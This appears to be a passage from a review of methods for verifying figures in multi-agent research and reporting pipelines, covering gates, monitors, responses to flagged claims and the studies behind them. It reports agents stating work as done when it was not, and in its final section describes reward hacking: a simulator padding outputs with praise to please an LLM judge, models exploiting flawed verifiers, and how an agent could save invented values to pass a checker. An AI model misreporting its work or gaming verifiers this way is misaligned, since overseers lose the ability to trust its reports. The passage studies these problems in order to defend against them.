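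Differences between kinds of error are easier to interpret when one study used the same verifier on all of them. Opus 5.5 caught all six absent numbers but only 60% of misattributed ones. If it had been equally good at catching both kinds and had caught the same total, it would have caught all six absent numbers about 6% of the time. These counts alone are weak evidence of a real difference, but a difference is plausible because the entries given to the model contained the misattributed values.

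## Where to place the check and what to do with a flagged claim

Catching a false figure only helps if someone corrects it before a reader relies on it. A check on the finished report covers everything the reader will see, but by then other agents may have based more claims on the false figure. A check between stages can catch the figure earlier. Either way, the developer has to decide what happens to a flagged claim, knowing that some flags will be wrong.

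### Four agents in sequence

Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, followed false figures through a pipeline of agents. A Researcher extracts figures from company filings, an Analyst calculates changes and ratios, a Writer turns them into a narrative, and a Reviewer checks the narrative for internal consistency. Each later agent receives only the previous agent's text, so the Reviewer never sees the filings.

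Suppose the Researcher gives Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion when the filing lists $63.1 billion. The Analyst uses the wrong figure to calculate an increase of 8.3%, and the Writer attributes the increase to supply-chain problems. The Reviewer finds the text coherent and approves it.

The experiment used 140 questions from FinanceBench, a set of questions with known answers about real filings. Singh and Pawar altered 346 figures in the Researcher's output before the Analyst received it. They changed dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15% to 40%, and percentages by 3 to 12 percentage points. All four agents ran on GPT-4o mini, an old model by 2026 standards.

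Two checkers then examined the output of every stage. GPT-4o, without access to any sources, flagged 72.0% of the altered figures in the Researcher's output but only 50.9% in the Reviewer's. A program that compared numbers with the correct values caught 91.9% and 67.1%, respectively. Both detection rates fell most at the Analyst stage, which turned figures into growth rates and ratios. Singh and Pawar give no false-alarm rate for GPT-4o.

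Part of this decline is harmless, because a checker can't catch a figure that a later agent left out. A second experiment, with agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, counted the altered figures still in the text at each stage. It also tested *gates*, programs between the agents that compare numbers with reference values and pass a correction to the next agent when the two differ by more than 2%.

| Output of | Altered figures still present, no gates | With gates |
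|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 96.8% | 96.8% |
| Analyst | 92.2% | 70.2% |
| Writer | 65.9% | 24.6% |
| Reviewer | 60.7% | 16.2% |

Without gates, the share fell by only five points at the Reviewer stage, so reviewing the text without its sources removed few errors. With gates, 96 of the 140 final reports contained none of the altered figures, compared with 26 without gates. Some of those reports may still have been wrong, because a report that dropped the altered $71.2 billion would be counted among them even if it kept the 8.3%.

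Only one of the gates' 266 interventions rejected a correct value. That accuracy depends on having the right answers to compare with. In ordinary use, a gate would have to find the matching entry in a filing or tool output, the step that the rule-based checkers described earlier found hardest. Gates might also miss errors below 5% more often than larger ones, but the experiment didn't include any errors that small.

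### Does an early check beat a late one?

Singh and Pawar also ran the pipeline with a single check after the Reviewer, and 58.4% of the altered figures survived. They conclude that when a check happens matters more than whether it happens at all. The comparison doesn't support this, because no agent acted on the late check's flags. The check could not have changed the report, so the 2.3-point difference from the pipeline without checks is probably chance. A late check that sent its flags back for correction might have done much better.

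The first experiment is better evidence for checking early. The same program found about 92% of the altered figures at the first stage and 67% at the last, although some of the figures it didn't find at the last stage were no longer in the text.

If a developer can run only one gate, Singh and Pawar recommend putting it after the Researcher. That gate flagged 75.4% of the altered figures, and the other two raised the total only to 76.9%. However, 70.2% of the altered figures were still in the Analyst's output after the first gate, and most of the improvement came a stage later. The second gate flagged many of the same figures again, and the repeated correction may have removed them. No version of the pipeline had only the first gate, so the experiment can't show how well that gate works alone.

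To predict how many errors survive several gates, the paper multiplies the gates' miss rates:

```
0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 = 0.106
```

This gives 10.6%, but the measured survival was 16.2%. The formula assumes that the gates miss errors independently. If they did, about 89% of the altered figures would have received at least one flag, but only 77% did. The last factor is also too high, because it counts as misses figures that were no longer in the text.

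The gates appeared to make the reports less coherent. A model rated internal consistency at 3.93 out of 5 with gates, 4.44 with the late check and 4.16 with no check. But the late check changed nothing, so the difference between 4.44 and 4.16 shows roughly how much these scores vary by chance. Some of the loss was real, though, because in 87 of the 266 interventions the next agent removed the incorrect number without adding the correct one, leaving a gap in the report.

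Agents could also pass each other labelled data fields instead of prose, so that a figure keeps its source and meaning at every stage. Singh and Pawar did not test this, but it might prevent much of the problem that gates are meant to repair.

### A monitor that steps in after a tool error

Kaynar and colleagues put the check inside a single agent's run. Their monitor uses Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model than any of the four agents in their tool-failure experiments. It starts once an error appears in the record. After each later step, it reads the task, the record so far, and counts of repeated and consecutive failures. Up to five times per run, it can add an instruction to the agent's next turn, for example to stop repeating a call that will never succeed.

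When the agent submits its final answer, the monitor applies four checks:

1. **Grounding.** A program looks for the answer's main values in the tool outputs and rejects the answer if none of them appears.
2. **Restating.** If the answer contains no checkable value, the monitor asks the agent to state its result again.
3. **Recalculation.** For a sum, average or count, a program repeats the calculation from the rows that the tools returned. This happens before the grounding check can reject anything, so a correct total, such as the 80,105 hires in the bicycle example, can pass.
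4. **Drift.** Sonnet 4.6 judges whether the agent has answered a different question from the one asked.

A rejected answer goes back to the agent with an explanation, and the agent may revise and resubmit it once. The grounding check is lenient because a single matching value is enough to pass. Like any plain search for a value, it also misses misattributed figures.

The next table covers 2,100 runs per arrangement, each with a planted fault. "False" means a wrong or unsupported answer that the agent stated as fact.

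| Arrangement | Correct | False | Reported failure or gave no result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 45.6% | 17.3% | 37.1% |
| Instruction never to invent values | 44.9% | 13.7% | 41.4% |
| Monitor without the drift check | 54.7% | 13.4% | 31.9% |
| Full monitor | 56.3% | 10.8% | 33.0% |

The simple instruction reduced false answers about as much as the monitor without its drift check, with almost no overhead. Only the monitor helped agents recover the right answer. Most of that gain came from the two Llama agents, whose correct answers rose from 19% to 39% and from 33% to 55%. Some of the gain may come from a stronger model's advice, which the study did not test separately from the final checks. Step-by-step supervision took an average of 6.4 extra model calls per run, compared with the agent's own 11 steps.

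The monitor helped least when a tool returned only part of the data, the fault that led to the most false answers. The full version reduced false answers from 38.3% to 32.1%, and the version without the drift check did not reduce them at all. The monitor did not act in 224 of the 324 runs with this fault, because a shortened table produces no error message and a total calculated from half the rows passes the recalculation.

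### Five responses to a flag

| Response | If the flag is right | If the flag is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Block the report | Nobody sees the false figure | The reader loses the whole report |
| Delete the claim | The rest of the report survives | A true result disappears |
| Return it to the agent | The agent can correct the figure | Extra model calls, and possibly a right answer changed to a wrong one |
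| Run the tool again | A temporary fault may show up | Wasted time and computing, and new data may make a true claim look false |
| Send it to a person | Someone can look beyond the record | The reviewer's time |

**Blocking** works badly for long reports. With 200 figures and a false-alarm rate of 3%, a rule that blocks a report on any flag would stop nearly every report, even if all the figures were true. Blocking single answers is also a problem if the verifier is poor. An early version of the monitor asked a language model whether the answer was fabricated. Of its 118 rejections, 39 were of correct answers and 46 of wrong ones. Kaynar and colleagues therefore send answers back instead of blocking them.

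**Deleting** a claim can't add a false statement, but it can make the report less informative. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that reported adding a tooltip in seven places, although for one of them, a chart button, it had added only the supporting code. Deleting the sentence would hide the work the agent had done, whereas a good correction would keep it and name the unfinished button. Deletion does more damage when the verifier is cautious. Deleting every number that Alfaqeeh and colleagues' rule-based checker could not certify would remove about three quarters of a typical paper's results, even though most of those were traceable.

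Returning a flagged claim to the agent does little harm if the agent can defend a correct answer, but agents don't always do so. With the monitor, Claude Haiku 4.5's false answers fell by 6.9 percentage points, but its correct answers also fell, by 5.7 points. Some of the monitor's rejections were wrong because its recalculation step misread the task. Yang and colleagues recommend that feedback name the claim, the discrepancy and the record that settles it. The gaps left by Singh and Pawar's gates suggest that the verifier should also insert a correct value directly when it has one.

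**Running the tool again** helps only with some faults. In Kaynar and colleagues' test environment, a repeated call succeeded half the time after a timeout, a network error or a locked database. When the first call had returned partial data, the repeated call did too. It is also risky to rerun tools that send messages or place orders, since the second call could repeat the action.

Sending a claim to a person takes time and effort, but so does dealing with a false claim that was missed. Yang and colleagues traced 286 cases in which a user challenged a claim by a coding agent and the agent then admitted the problem or corrected it. Dealing with the problem took an average of 4.3 messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time, with medians of 3 messages and 5.6 minutes. These times don't include the user's own reading and thinking.

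Yang and colleagues advise reviewers to focus on claims that determine what they accept, deploy or build on. In one case, an agent wrote that a fix was "already on that PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes). The developers had merged those changes more than an hour before the agent created the fix, so anyone relying on the claim would have wrongly believed that the released code contained the fix.

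### Rules first, then a model, then a person

For numerical claims, Alfaqeeh and colleagues propose that the rule-based checker certify what it can, a language model sort the remaining numbers, and a person make the final decision on those.

Uncertified numbers need some sorting because there are more of them than most reviewers would want to trace by hand. If the rules certify 23% of the 147 eligible numbers in an average paper, about 113 are left.

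They did not test the whole routine with a reviewer, but they did compare the checker with Claude Opus 5.5 on 129 numbers, and the results show roughly how the routine would divide those numbers.

| Group | Numbers | Of these, unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Certified by the rules | 57 | 6 |
| Not certified, but accepted by the model | 50 | 10 |
| Not certified, and flagged by the model | 22 | 19 |

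The model's flags are a good place for a reviewer to start, since 19 of the 22 are right, but a reviewer who checked only those would leave 16 of the 35 unsupported numbers in the report. Checking the 50 numbers the model accepted as well could uncover ten of those 16.

Having the model check the certified numbers as well could improve the routine. The model disputed five of the 57, and all five were unsupported. If the reviewer always reaches the right verdict, the possible workloads compare as follows.

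| What the reviewer examines | Numbers to examine | Unsupported numbers found |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertified numbers that the model flags | 22 | 19 of 35 |
| All numbers that the model flags | 27 | 24 of 35 |
| All uncertified numbers | 72 | 29 of 35 |
| All uncertified numbers and the five disputed ones | 77 | 34 of 35 |

Reading five more numbers would find five more errors but require 57 extra model calls. The exact counts won't carry over to a typical paper, because the sample includes, by design, more certified numbers than usual.

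Alfaqeeh and colleagues also suggest reducing the number of flags by having agents insert values into a report directly from their result files instead of retyping them. They expect this would eliminate most of the misattribution in these papers. The agent would still have to choose the right entry.

### Learning to pass the check

An agent that receives a verifier's verdicts may learn to pass the check without becoming more accurate, even within a single run if it keeps revising until its report passes. The rule-based checker, for example, accepts result files written by programs that the agent itself wrote. In the bicycle example, an agent could save an invented 12.1 under the name `north_median_minutes`, and the checker would probably certify it. The agents in Alfaqeeh and colleagues' study had not revised their papers against the checker, so its 92% precision may not hold for agents that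 do.

The problem is worse in training, because reinforcement learning makes any high-scoring output more likely. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports an example from a model that simulates an agent's environment by predicting what the tool or computer would return after an action. A language model judged these predictions for qualities such as factual accuracy and consistency, and its scores made up most of the reward.

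The simulator learned to add praise to its own predictions, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", or to repeat key terms from the judge's instructions. This raised its scores without making the simulation more faithful. In response, the developers based a tenth of the reward on programs that check for a correct result, told the judge to require an exact match wherever the right output is fixed, and removed everything except the prediction from the simulator's output before judging it. They don't report how large the effect was or how much each measure reduced it.

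*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) reports a similar failure. Before training, a model scored 0.731 on an exact verifier. After 150 training steps with a flawed verifier, its score on the flawed verifier reached 0.940, but its exact score had fallen to 0.667. With another flawed verifier, which measured only recall, the model's final score was 0.974, but its exact score was 0.692. Its average number of citations also rose from 6.1 to 7.4. Training with the exact verifier raised the exact score to an average of 0.871, so the flaws in the verifiers caused the decline, not the training.

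Using a stronger model as the verifier reduces the problem. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared training with two verifiers: GPT-4o mini, which agreed with a reference panel on 76% to 82% of judgments, and GPT-OSS-120B, which agreed on 92%. The stronger verifier gave less undeserved credit, but the panel still rejected some of the criteria that it newly marked as met after training. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for science, ranks learned verifiers below checks that execute code for this reason.

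A rising acceptance rate could mean that reports are more accurate or that the research agent is better at evading the verifier, and developers can't tell which from the verifier's own statistics. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes cases with the same record of verdicts during training but different trends in correctness. Developers therefore need a test that plays no part in the training, such as a sample of reports that people have checked against the records.

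If the reward depends only on avoiding false claims, an agent can also satisfy the verifier by leaving out most of its findings. Yang and colleagues suggest testing a scoring method on three reports of the same work: one that overstates the results, one that describes them accurately, and one that hedges everything. All three should get the same task score, and the accurate one should get the highest reporting score. They have not yet tested whether training with such feedback would make agents' reports more accurate without slowing their work.
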